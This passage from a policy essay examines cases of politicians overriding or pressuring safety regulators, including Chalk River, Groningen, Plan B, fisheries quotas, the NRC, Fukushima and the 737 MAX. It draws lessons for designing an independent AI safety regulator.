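In 2005 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission renewed the licence of the National Research Universal reactor on condition that its operator, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), finish seven safety upgrades by the end of the year. AECL wrote that it had done so. Two years later, the regulator's staff discovered that two cooling pumps were still not connected to an emergency power supply designed to survive an earthquake. The Federal Court's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009) said the licence required this connection. But Talisman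 International's *Atomic Energy of Canada Limited National Research Universal Reactor Safety System Upgrades* (2008), a review commissioned by the regulator and AECL, called it a commitment by AECL rather than a specific licence condition. The review also found that some of the regulator's staff had known about the missing connection and had not told their managers.

AECL shut the reactor for routine maintenance on 19 November 2007. According to an account on the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's website, the regulator's staff then advised against restarting it, and AECL kept it shut. Linda Keen, the regulator's president, later pointed out that the regulator had never issued an order. But AECL's chief nuclear officer told parliament that, given the staff's opinion, keeping the reactor shut was the only prudent choice (openparliament.ca, 2007).

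AECL proposed restarting with one pump connected. The regulator wanted a safety case and a hearing first, though it offered to meet within 24 hours instead of the usual 60 days. AECL dropped the proposal, then revived it and promised the documents by 13 December. On Saturday 8 December, the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, called Keen and asked for an immediate hearing.

By then hospitals were postponing scans. Karen Gulenchyn, a specialist who advised the health minister, estimated that postponement could seriously harm the patient in about 10 per cent of cases and could delay treatment or cause avoidable suffering in another 50 per cent, while the rest could safely wait. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #13 for Natural Resources in the 39th Parliament*, Gulenchyn expected shortages to become unmanageable within a week of parliament's decision if the reactor stayed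 shut.

On the morning of 11 December, Keen received a government directive that the regulator should take account of patients who needed isotopes. That afternoon, ministers introduced a bill to let AECL run the reactor for 120 days regardless of its licence requirements for the pumps. The bill became law the next day with support from all parties, one day before the date by which AECL had promised to deliver its documents. Lunn's stated reason was that the government could not put Canadians' lives in jeopardy (openparliament.ca).

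Keen accepted that parliament had the right to decide. The regulator's mandate covered nuclear safety but not the supply of isotopes, so Keen thought elected representatives should weigh one against the other.

Specialists disagreed about the size of the nuclear risk. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources' *Evidence* (2008), Keen put the chance of fuel failure with neither pump connected at 1 in 1,000, compared with an international standard of 1 in a million. AECL (2008) replied that no such standard existed for fuel failures. AECL assumed that a severe earthquake would strike the reactor once in 1,000 years, and that the fuel would fail only if the grid, the diesel generators and the batteries all failed too and staff did nothing for about an hour.

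AECL had an interest in a low estimate, but a former director-general at the regulator made similar criticisms. In *Never a real nuclear danger*, Waddington (2008) objected that Keen had compared the chance of damaged fuel with a standard written for new reactors and for accidents that seriously harm the public. In AECL's worst case, the most exposed member of the public would receive 2.4 millisieverts of radiation, less than half the regulator's limit of 5.

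No accident followed, but this is weak evidence that parliament was right. If Keen's 1 in 1,000 was a yearly figure, the chance of fuel failure in 120 days was about 1 in 3,000, so four uneventful months were almost certain even if parliament was wrong. AECL also connected one pump before it restarted the reactor on 16 December, so the reactor never ran under the new law in the condition Keen had described. AECL connected the second pump on 1 February, and the regulator resumed full oversight in April (Dalton, 2008, *Canadian Regulators Resume Full Oversight Of Research Reactor*).

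It is fairer to judge the decision by what parliament knew at the time. Some patients faced serious harm within days, and a nuclear accident was very unlikely even on Keen's figure, so the restart looks defensible. It is harder to say whether parliament needed to act that week. The regulator might have approved a one-pump restart soon after receiving AECL's documents, although Talisman International found that neither side's staff expected a quick resolution. The law also did not reduce the country's dependence on one old reactor, which a heavy-water leak later shut down again for a long repair (Electricity Forum, *NRU reactor not likely to go online before 2010*).

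Keen's dismissal is harder to defend. Lunn, who was also the minister responsible for AECL, wrote on 27 December questioning her judgement. On 15 January 2008, the night before she was due to testify to a parliamentary committee, the cabinet removed her as president for failing to show leadership in the crisis. She sued and lost. The government could remove an ordinary member of the commission only for cause, but the president held that post "at pleasure". The judge added that the government's treatment of her would have been unfair if the presidency had carried the same protection as membership.

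Parliament's override was public, applied to one reactor and expired after 120 days, but Keen's dismissal could affect every later decision by a regulator who feared the same treatment. She testified that it would put a chill through similar bodies, and that people who called to offer support did so from home rather than from their offices. She gave this account two weeks after the government dismissed her, and such an effect is difficult to measure. The reactor's restart did not depend on her dismissal, which came a month later. An AI law could therefore let parliament decide in emergencies while protecting the head of the regulator from dismissal.

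### Groningen's gas

Dutch ministers set aside the mining regulator's advice on Groningen without any formal act, by asking for more research while extraction continued.

The Groningen field, in the north of the Netherlands, was among the largest gas fields in the world. NAM, owned by Shell and ExxonMobil, began extracting gas there in 1963, in partnership with the state. *Groningers before Gas*, the English volume of the 2023 report by the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, reports that the field earned the country about €363 billion over six decades. Extraction also caused earthquakes. They were small by international standards, but they happened only about 3 kilometres down, under soft soil that could amplify the shaking.

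In August 2012 a quake of magnitude 3.6 struck near the village of Huizinge. Officials and companies had believed for years that no quake there could exceed 3.9, although the study behind that figure had left a 16 per cent chance of a stronger one. Two employees of the regulator, State Supervision of Mines, reanalysed only the quakes from the Groningen field and concluded that the data could not support any upper limit.

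In January 2013 the regulator advised cutting production as far and as fast as realistically possible. The economic affairs minister, Henk Kamp, commissioned studies instead. Production rose from about 48 billion cubic metres in 2012 to 54 billion in 2013.

The main public justification was security of supply. Homes in the Netherlands and neighbouring countries burned gas of the unusual quality found at Groningen, and a sudden shortage in winter could have been dangerous. But GasTerra, which sold the gas, had told the ministry in late 2012 that production could fall by 20 billion cubic metres a year without endangering supply. Kamp's officials did not pass this on. In spring 2013, GasTerra warned them that the year's output would be unusually high and said it could still adjust, but they told it to carry on.

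The next year's decision was more openly about money. On the regulator's advice, Kamp first proposed a limit of 40 billion cubic metres. The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, objected that the planned reductions would be "an enormous loss for the budget", and the cabinet settled on 42.5 billion.

Residents and local authorities had more success in court. In November 2015 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, set a lower limit than the minister had, and in 2017 it ruled that the minister had not properly weighed residents' safety. After another strong earthquake in 2018, the cabinet decided to end extraction, and production stopped in October 2023. Each cut the regulator had recommended proved possible without serious supply problems.

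By the end of 2022, residents had filed more than 267,000 damage reports. Over 27,000 buildings needed reinforcement, and builders had finished only about 30 per cent of them. The damage resulted from decades of extraction, and many of the quakes would have happened even if Kamp had followed the advice at once. Nobody can say how much was caused by the extra gas extracted in 2013.

The inquiry concluded that the state and the oil companies had structurally ignored the interests of Groningen's people, and called the 2013 decision a "gross infringement" of those interests. Prime Minister Mark Rutte told parliament that the cabinet had too little information to decide differently, NL Times reported. The inquiry partly agreed, since Kamp had not seen GasTerra's figures. But his own ministry held them, and the inquiry blamed him for not questioning his officials more closely. Hans Vijlbrief, the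 minister responsible for mining when the report came out, said he felt "shame more than anything else", according to DutchNews' *Ministers, Shell admit failings over Groningen gas fields* (2023).

The regulator could close smaller gas fields for safety reasons, but the ministry had excluded Groningen from that power because the country depended on its gas. An AI regulator could likewise lack the power to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks already depend on, or have the power but be unable to use it.

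The inspectors also kept their finding separate from the political decision. Harry van der Meijden, a former head of the regulator, testified to having deliberately avoided learning the minimum production needed for secure supply, for fear that it would influence the safety advice. This protected the finding, but it left the regulator unable to challenge the ministry when officials exaggerated how much gas the country needed. Someone independent has to check the minister's claims as well.

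### Emergency contraception in the United States

Sebelius's decision kept the morning-after pill Plan B One-Step off the open shelves, so it resembles the Fable 5 suspension more than it resembles Chalk River. Plan B One-Step is a single pill that can prevent pregnancy after sex and works best when taken soon afterwards.

Politics had affected the FDA's decisions on an earlier version of the pill under a Republican president. In December 2003, the FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favor of letting pharmacies sell Plan B without a prescription. A senior FDA official refused the application the next year. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, later found the process unusual, partly because the officials who would normally have signed the refusal disagreed with it. In 2006 the FDA allowed sales without a prescription to adults. In 2009 a federal judge, Edward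 Korman, found that political considerations had influenced the agency and ordered it to allow these sales to 17-year-olds as well.

In 2011, the manufacturer of Plan B One-Step applied to remove the pill's remaining age limit. The FDA's reviewers supported the application. The agency's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed that there was good scientific evidence that the pill was safe and effective for all females who could become pregnant, and that younger girls could understand how to use it. On 7 December, President Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, directed Hamburg to refuse the application.

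Sebelius gave a scientific reason. About 10 per cent of girls can become pregnant by the age of 11, but the manufacturer's studies had not covered the youngest of them. Obama said he had not taken part in the decision but supported it, and mentioned his two daughters.

In *Tummino v. Hamburg*, decided in April 2013, Judge Korman ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions on the emergency contraceptive pill. He called Sebelius's action "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent." A minister might reasonably want more evidence than usual for a medicine that 11-year-olds could buy, but Korman objected that Sebelius had not applied this standard to any other medicine. He noted that the FDA let shops sell medicines that were more dangerous to children with only a warning on the label. Very few 11-year-olds were likely to use the pill.

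The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in June 2013. The FDA approved Plan B One-Step for sale without age limits on 20 June, a little over 18 months after the refusal. In the meantime, adults also had a harder time buying it, because pharmacies kept it behind the counter to check customers' ages.

Nobody has a good estimate of the harm this did. Some women and girls presumably failed to get the pill in time, but a 2007 review by Raymond, Trussell and Polis found that easier access to emergency contraception had not measurably reduced unintended pregnancies across populations. The argument against the override therefore rests mainly on the weak reasons given for it and on unequal treatment.

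Korman examined the reasons Sebelius gave for overriding the FDA, without ruling that a health secretary could never direct the agency. Duties to give reasons therefore matter a great deal when a minister keeps the power to override. A court could review a decision about an AI model in the same way, but perhaps too slowly, since a company that releases a new model every two months would have released nine while this case was going on.

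### European catch limits

The European Union limits how much of each fish stock its fleets may catch. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises on most stocks in the north-east Atlantic. The European Commission then proposes limits, and fisheries ministers from the member states set them, often after negotiating with Britain and Norway over shared stocks.

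Ministers have a strong incentive to set catch limits above the scientific advice. Each country receives a largely fixed share of the total catch limit, so a minister who wants more fish for their fleet usually has to argue for a higher total. The fleet benefits immediately, while every country shares the later losses from a smaller stock.

*Fisheries mismanagement* (O'Leary et al., 2011) compared catch limits with scientific advice for 11 fish stocks from 1987 to 2011. Ministers set the limit above the advice in 68 per cent of decisions, and limits averaged 33 per cent above the recommended level. A wider study, *Landing the blame* (Carpenter et al., 2016), covered 2001 to 2015. About seven limits in ten exceeded the advice, by an average of 20 per cent, and the excess shrank over the period.

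A 2013 reform required the EU to reduce fishing to sustainable levels by 2020. Ministers still set catch limits above scientific advice for many stocks. The New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, counted 55 such limits in the main north-east Atlantic negotiations for 2019, which together exceeded the advice by about 312,000 tonnes. Britain's government fisheries laboratory found that fewer than half the limits Britain had negotiated for 2024, mostly with the EU and other neighbours, were consistent with the advice. For 2026, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) recommended catching no cod in the North Sea and nearby waters, but the EU, Britain and Norway cut the limit by 44 per cent instead.

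Some of these departures have a reasonable purpose. Nets set for haddock also catch cod, and EU rules generally require boats to land what they catch instead of throwing it back. A cod limit of zero might therefore force boats to stop fishing for haddock too. In January 2024 the EU's Court of Justice upheld limits above zero for several stocks that fleets catch by accident, although the scientists had advised no catch. A count of departures doesn't distinguish these small allowances from a minister's favours to the home fleet.

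The advice can also be wrong. Froese and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that ICES had repeatedly overestimated the size of depleted stocks and predicted recoveries that never happened. If so, ministers could have followed the advice exactly and still allowed too much fishing. Comparing catch limits with the advice therefore measures how closely politicians follow it, and only indirectly how much damage they do.

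### The American rule on catch limits

In the United States, eight regional councils of state officials, fishing interests and other appointees propose catch limits for federal waters. Since Congress amended the main fisheries law in 2006, a council may set a limit below the level its scientific committee recommends, but not above it. Congress required such limits by 2010 for stocks that fleets were already overfishing, and by 2011 for most others.

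The councils still make a political choice, but before the scientists calculate the catch limit. Scientists can only estimate the overfishing limit, the largest catch a stock can sustain that year, so a council's risk policy sets the acceptable chance of exceeding the true limit. Federal guidelines cap this chance at 50 per cent. The Mid-Atlantic council's policy allows up to 49 per cent for very abundant stocks and a smaller chance for depleted ones.

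A common method treats the logarithm of the true limit as following a bell curve. If L is the scientists' central estimate, σ the spread of the curve and P the accepted chance of overfishing, the recommended catch C is

C = L × exp(σ × z(P))

where z(P) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion P of the area below it. For any chance below 50 per cent, z is negative, so the recommended catch is lower than the central estimate. The Pacific council uses a starting σ of 0.5 for its best-studied groundfish and 1.0 for those with weaker data. For a stock with a central estimate of 10,000 tonnes, the formula gives these catches:

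| Accepted chance of overfishing | Good data (σ = 0.5) | Weaker data (σ = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9,390 tonnes | 8,820 tonnes |
| 40% | 8,810 tonnes | 7,760 tonnes |
| 25% | 7,140 tonnes | 5,090 tonnes |

A council that wants a larger catch can accept more risk, but its policy then applies to other stocks too. Better data also raise the permitted catch, which gives the industry a reason to support research. An AI law could similarly let a well-tested model operate with a smaller safety margin, which would reward developers for giving testers better access.

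American fisheries improved under this system. In 2007, fleets were catching too much from 17 per cent of the stocks whose status the government knew. By 2023, that share had fallen to 6 per cent. The share of stocks that were already too small, which US law calls "overfished", fell more slowly, from 24 to 18 per cent. One would expect this if the limits worked, because a fleet can cut its catch in a season while a depleted stock may need decades to recover.

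The binding rule probably explains only part of the improvement. Congress had required councils to rebuild depleted stocks since 1996, and some fisheries had also reduced their fleets or given each boat its own share of the catch. The set of stocks with a known status also changed. Europe improved without a binding rule. The EU's scientific advisers reported that the share of assessed north-east Atlantic stocks subject to overfishing fell from about 75 per cent to about 40 per cent over roughly a decade. Ministers were following the advice more closely by then, though they had no legal duty to match it.

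A limit can fail even when politicians obey it, as happened with Gulf of Maine cod. Pershing and colleagues found in 2015 that the stock had collapsed even though the fleet mostly stayed within its quotas. The quotas were too high because the scientists' models had not allowed for rapidly warming water, in which fewer young cod survived. When a technical finding is legally binding, any mistakes in it are binding too, and AI testers have far less data than fisheries scientists do.

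A determined minister can also get around the American rule. In June 2017 the Commerce Department, which oversees federal fisheries, extended that year's season for private anglers catching red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico from 3 days to 42. The department acknowledged in its notice that anglers would substantially exceed their catch limit and that the extension could delay the stock's recovery by up to six years. It cited benefits to coastal communities and the prospect of better cooperation with the Gulf states. Two environmental groups sued in July, but the season ended in September before any court ruled.

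## Whether legal independence produces independent behaviour

The Commerce Department extended the red snapper season in 2017 despite a binding rule. Legal protection for a regulator can also fail, if ministers ignore it or if staff give in before anyone tests it. Political scientists have tried to measure how often it works, mostly by comparing the statutes of Western European regulators with what happens to the people who run those agencies.

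### Scoring a regulator's independence

*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) scores 106 regulators in 17 countries from 0, where a ministry does the regulating itself, to 1, for full independence. The score is the average of five parts, each based on factual questions about the regulator's legal position.

| Part of the score | An answer worth 1 | An answer worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
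| Head of the agency | Nobody can dismiss the head | The appointer can dismiss the head at will |
| Management board | Members serve more than eight years | Members have no fixed term |
| Relations with government and parliament | Only a court can overturn the agency's decisions | The government can overturn them unconditionally |
| Money and organisation | Fees from the industry pay for the agency | The government pays for it |
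| Powers | The agency alone regulates | The agency only gives advice |

The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. Telecoms and electricity regulators scored about twice as high as those responsible for medicines, food safety and the environment. Gilardi argues that this is because governments protect regulators mainly to reassure investors, who matter most in industries with expensive networks. An AI safety regulator would have more in common with the regulators that scored low.

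Large changes can have little effect on the score. Dismissal is one of six questions about the agency's head, and a law that allows it only for reasons unrelated to policy earns 0.67. If the six questions count equally, losing that protection lowers the total by 0.67 ÷ 6 ÷ 5, or about 0.02, and by about 0.04 if the board loses it too. Trump v. Slaughter would therefore barely change an American commission's score, although it lets a president replace the leadership immediately. Industry fees earn full marks because Gilardi measures only distance from politicians, so an AI regulator would score higher if developers funded it entirely.

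The OECD's latest survey covered 149 regulators of energy, communications, rail, air transport and water (*The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators*). On a scale from 0 to 6, average independence in OECD countries rose only from 4.11 in 2018 to 4.14 in 2023 (*Governance of sector regulators*). Independent panels helped choose the leaders of just 46 per cent of regulators. These bodies mainly regulate markets, so the figures are a loose guide to safety agencies.

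### Comparing the score with conduct

*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared the legal and actual independence of 16 regulators and found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. The evidence of actual independence included how often staff moved to and from politics or industry, how often they met people from each, and who influenced the budget. The study used fuzzy-set analysis, which treats independence as a matter of degree and looks for combinations of conditions that go with it.

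Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) show in *The independence of regulatory authorities* that Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less independent in practice. Across the 16 regulators studied, legal independence accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in independence from politicians, and with so few cases even that could be due to chance.

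In a larger study, *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) found a modest effect using the career dates of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators. They could not observe interference directly, so they inferred it from how often a regulator's chief changed within six months of a new government and how quickly chiefs turned over in general.

Hanretty and Koop found almost no simple correlation (0.03) between regulators' legal and actual independence. A relationship appeared only after they controlled for how firmly each country upheld the rule of law and how many parties or institutions had to agree to a change in policy. A regulator one standard deviation higher on legal independence was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on actual independence. A one standard deviation difference in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more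 than twice that effect. Greece would have needed both Norway's respect for law and one of the strongest regulatory statutes in the sample to make its financial regulator as independent as Germany's.

Turnover is an imperfect sign of independence, because a chief may last by being obedient. Hanretty and Koop found little evidence of this among chiefs who had served 12 years or more. Their result is also somewhat fragile, because the effect of legal independence was no longer statistically significant when they counted departures within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six.

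Ministers can respond to legal independence by taking more care over whom they appoint. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, traced the party ties of about 700 senior appointees in 16 countries. In the fifth of cases with the weakest legal protection, 14 per cent of appointees had links to a governing party, compared with 35 per cent in the fifth with the strongest. The pattern held after he allowed for differences between countries. A party link doesn't prove that an appointee takes orders, but a minister who can't later dismiss the head of an AI regulator has good reason to appoint an ally. A long, protected term would shield that ally from the next government.

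The same studies offer some support for the fear that independence from ministers brings regulators closer to industry. Gilardi and Maggetti report that agencies with little independence from politicians tended to be more independent of companies, though they found no general pattern of capture. Thatcher's *Regulation after delegation* also found mixed evidence. Senior regulators mostly had careers separate from the industries they oversaw, and in some countries they fought companies in court.

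Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent of ministers both in law and in practice, and it had more than 2,500 staff. Critics still blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Ministers had wanted light regulation too, so more political control might not have helped.

### The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

Until 1974 one American agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then abolished it and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to AllGov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Few safety regulators anywhere had stronger legal protection than the NRC. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and the statute let a president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

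Reformers thought the NRC had used its independence badly. President Trump made their case in a May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order said that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, and that of the few the NRC had authorised since, only two had entered commercial operation. It criticised the NRC for billing applicants by the hour, so that slow reviews brought in more money. It also criticised the agency for assuming that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm, and for paying too little attention to pollution from other power plants. Congress had made a similar but milder complaint in 2024, when it told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

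Slow licensing was a problem. The NRC took nearly four years to license two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece defending the reforms. But in 2007 the NRC expected at least 20 applications for 29 reactors, and most of those reactors were never built. Cheap gas and high construction costs were much of the reason, and a faster regulator could not have changed either.

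Trump's order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide on keeping an old one running. If the agency takes longer, a fee cap stops it from billing the applicant for the extra hours. The order also required staff cuts and a "wholesale revision" of the rules, which the NRC would carry out with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting group.

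On 13 June 2025, three weeks after the order, Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. The White House gave none of the reasons for removal listed in the statute, and Hanson called the dismissal contrary to law. The Supreme Court did not decide Slaughter until a year later, so the statutory protection failed while it was still in force. In September, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the administration could dismiss him on any given day.

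Other departments gained influence as well. E&E News, citing three unnamed people, reported in July 2025 that a DOGE representative had told the commission's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had tested. According to Freedom Bunker, Seth Cohen, a lawyer from the DOGE team who has since taken a senior legal post at the Energy Department, served on the steering committee for the new rules.

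The final rule on reactors tested elsewhere is milder than that report suggested. Applicants may reuse data from the Departments of Energy and Defense, but the NRC must still review each reactor itself. After objections, the agency added a passage confirming that safety standards had not changed, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

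The commission's workforce also fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to figures from Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that Freedom Bunker cites. About 740 people left and 270 joined. The agency dismissed only four, and nine in ten departures were retirements or resignations. A federal freeze slowed hiring, though by spring 2026 new hires again outnumbered departures. Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its "most experienced folks".

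So far the agency has become faster with fewer staff. In September 2026 it approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Most of the officials and outside parties the GAO consulted weren't worried about safety or delays, but the GAO thought it was too soon to judge whether simpler procedures had made up for the lost staff. A quick approval may reflect a better process or a less careful one, and it will take decades of accident data to tell which.

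The changes continued on 3 November, when the NRC published rules setting strict deadlines for completing hearings, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers. Two weeks later it published a rule narrowing the work of its outside safety advisers. They would no longer routinely review licence renewals, and would lose the power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

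The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that "independence does not mean isolation" and that rising demand for power requires quicker decisions (Acharya, 2026). Crowell was still publicly criticising the staff losses almost a year after Hanson's dismissal, so the dismissal did not silence every commissioner. But he did so without the secure tenure Congress had intended, and a more cautious commissioner might have kept quiet.

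### Capture in Japan and at the aviation regulator

Before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japan's main nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by parliament reported in 2012 that the accident was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, and called the regulators' independence "a mockery".

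The commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, but the regulators did not make TEPCO fix this. The regulators had also told power companies they need not plan for a long blackout, then asked the companies to write the justification. The companies understood the technology better than the regulators and used that advantage to delay new rules.

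The regulator had hardly any distance from ministers, so distance did not cause this capture. The ministry and the companies wanted the same thing. In 2012 Japan created a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority, with limits on staff returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, its first such refusal. The public had also turned against nuclear power by then, so the new structure may only partly explain the refusal.

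The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it lets selected employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. During development, Boeing increased the most MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. After bad sensor readings triggered MCAS, two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

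A House committee's 2020 report criticised both Boeing and the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of the employees who did checks for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. Congress was partly responsible because it had repeatedly encouraged the FAA to delegate more. In 2020 Congress tightened the system but kept delegation, because the FAA still needed the manufacturers' expertise.

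Both regulators were part of government departments and depended on companies for knowledge. An AI regulator could depend on companies in a similar way even if no minister could give it orders.

### Sources of pressure besides dismissal

Politicians' most regular opportunity to influence a regulator is its budget. Among 57 regulators in 31 countries, 90 per cent had single-year budgets, according to the OECD's *Equipping agile and autonomous regulators*. For more than a quarter, the executive could change an approved budget without the legislature. A minister who disliked an AI regulator's findings could cut the computing budget for its tests without changing its legal powers.

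If five developers paid for the regulator through equal levies and one stopped releasing models in the country, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income. A cap like the NRC's adds another pressure. If a review costs $50,000 a day and the regulator can't charge for it after 30 days, spending ten more days on a worrying result would cost the agency $500,000, while approving the model on time would cost it nothing. A legislature could avoid both pressures by fixing a compulsory levy for several years and paying for extra testing from a reserve.

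Low pay limits whom a regulator can hire. About three in four regulators in the OECD survey followed government pay scales, and 51 per cent had trouble filling specialist posts. Slow recruitment makes this worse. Hiring at the NRC took 148 days on average, according to an inspector general's report described by FEDweek. A leading AI developer might release two models in that time. A government could also weaken an AI regulator just by freezing recruitment. If a team of 40 testers shrank by the same proportion as the NRC, it would lose six or seven people, perhaps including everyone who could judge biological risks.

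Nearly all the people who left the NRC retired or resigned, so protection against dismissal would have kept few of them. Staff also need protection from transfers and from managers who rewrite their conclusions. Otherwise, a manager could move an AI specialist to another project the week before an unwelcome finding was due. CAISI has had several changes of leadership this year, and a tester there might reasonably wonder who would defend an unwelcome report.

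Regulators also face pressure from industry through the jobs it offers their staff. Energy regulators recruit 47 per cent of their staff from the private sector, according to the OECD. An older survey of 48 regulators, *Being an Independent Regulator*, found that more than half placed no limits on the jobs professional staff could hold before joining or after leaving. Even without a bribe, a tester who hoped to work for an AI developer later might hesitate to delay its most important model.

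A minister can use a tester's past job at a developer to call the tester biased. Collin Burns's short time at CAISI shows how easily that can happen. Barring staff from reviewing a former employer's models would partly answer that accusation, but is hard with a small team. If six of a regulator's ten cybersecurity specialists came from one developer, only four could test that company's models. A paid waiting period before staff join a developer would probably deter fewer applicants to the regulator than a long unpaid ban.

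Developers also control what the regulator can see. If access is voluntary, a company can offer less after a critical report, or hand over a model too late for serious testing. Ministers can restrict access too, by withholding security clearances or classified evidence. A statute could give the regulator a right to test the model with its safeguards removed and to inspect its training records. It should also require developers to report late changes, so that the regulator doesn't test one version of a model and approve another, as the FAA did with MCAS.

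## Rules that limit and expose overrides

Protecting a regulator's staff and budget doesn't settle what happens when a minister disagrees with its findings. A law that leaves ministers some power to override findings can still require them to do so openly, give proper reasons and end the override after a fixed time.

### Publishing the finding first

If a regulator publishes its finding before the minister decides, the minister cannot quietly change or ignore it. The halt to CAISI's reports on American models removed that check. But publishing a full account of how a model helps somebody make a pathogen would be dangerous, so a regulator could publish its conclusions and put the risky details in a sealed annex for the minister, security-cleared legislators and the courts.

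Britain did something similar with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. A centre in Oxfordshire examined the company's products for security flaws, and an oversight board led by government cybersecurity officials published reports on its work. In 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Telephone companies privately received details of several hundred flaws. In January 2020 ministers still allowed Huawei a limited role in the 5G network, and 38 of the government's own MPs rebelled that March. The board's reports informed the debate, but ministers banned the company's 5G equipment in July mainly because new US sanctions threatened its supply of chips.

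The annex is the weak point, because officials can hide an embarrassing conclusion there by claiming it would be dangerous to publish. The regulator, not the minister, should choose what to seal, and the cleared legislators should be able to challenge that choice. Publishing the finding when the minister receives it would also leave less time to pressure the regulator into softening it.

### Reasons that match the science

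In 1998 the European Union had to decide whether farmers could keep feeding animals the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Denmark had banned it, fearing that resistant bacteria would spread to people. That July, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition advised that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. According to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case, the committee wanted figures on how much resistance came from livestock before making a full assessment. Denmark submitted a new study within days, and in December the EU's governments banned the antibiotic despite the committee's advice.

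The manufacturer, Pfizer, sued. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance held that political institutions may depart from expert advice, but must give specific reasons of at least the same scientific level as the advice. A minister could not reject a toxicology report just by citing public concern. The governments met this standard by citing the Danish study and reports from other scientific bodies, and the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims.

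*Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court of First Instance* criticises the judges for applying their own requirements leniently and for missing a chance to demand better alternative evidence. The same problem could arise with AI, because a minister who wants to release a model can probably find a qualified person to defend it, perhaps at the company that built it. A law could at least make the minister name these advisers and disclose who pays them.

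The Pfizer standard suits disagreements about facts. A minister who accepts that a model carries a 2 per cent risk, but thinks its benefits justify that risk, does not need a rival scientific report. The law should let the minister give that reason openly, as the EU does for countries that refuse genetically modified crops.

### A duty to reply

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to act on its findings. When it sends the transportation secretary a recommendation, the secretary must accept or refuse it in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The public can read the reply. The board reports that recipients have acted on more than four-fifths of its recommendations.

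The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a similar arrangement with the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons plants. If the energy secretary rejects a recommendation, the board can repeat it, and the secretary must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress. Outright rejections have been rare, though in 2019 the department refused a recommendation on protecting workers from a release of radioactive tritium at a plant in South Carolina.

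A department can comply with a duty to reply and still do nothing for years. After a crash in 1969, the transportation board first called for automatic systems to prevent train collisions. Congress required them only in 2008, after 25 people died in Chatsworth, California, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. A department can also make future recommendations harder to write. In 2018 the Energy Department restricted the nuclear board's access to its sites and information, and Congress had to strengthen the board's rights the next year.

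Ninety days would be too long for AI, because a developer might release another model before the reply arrived. A week would be a reasonable deadline for a minister.

### A high threshold and a way round it

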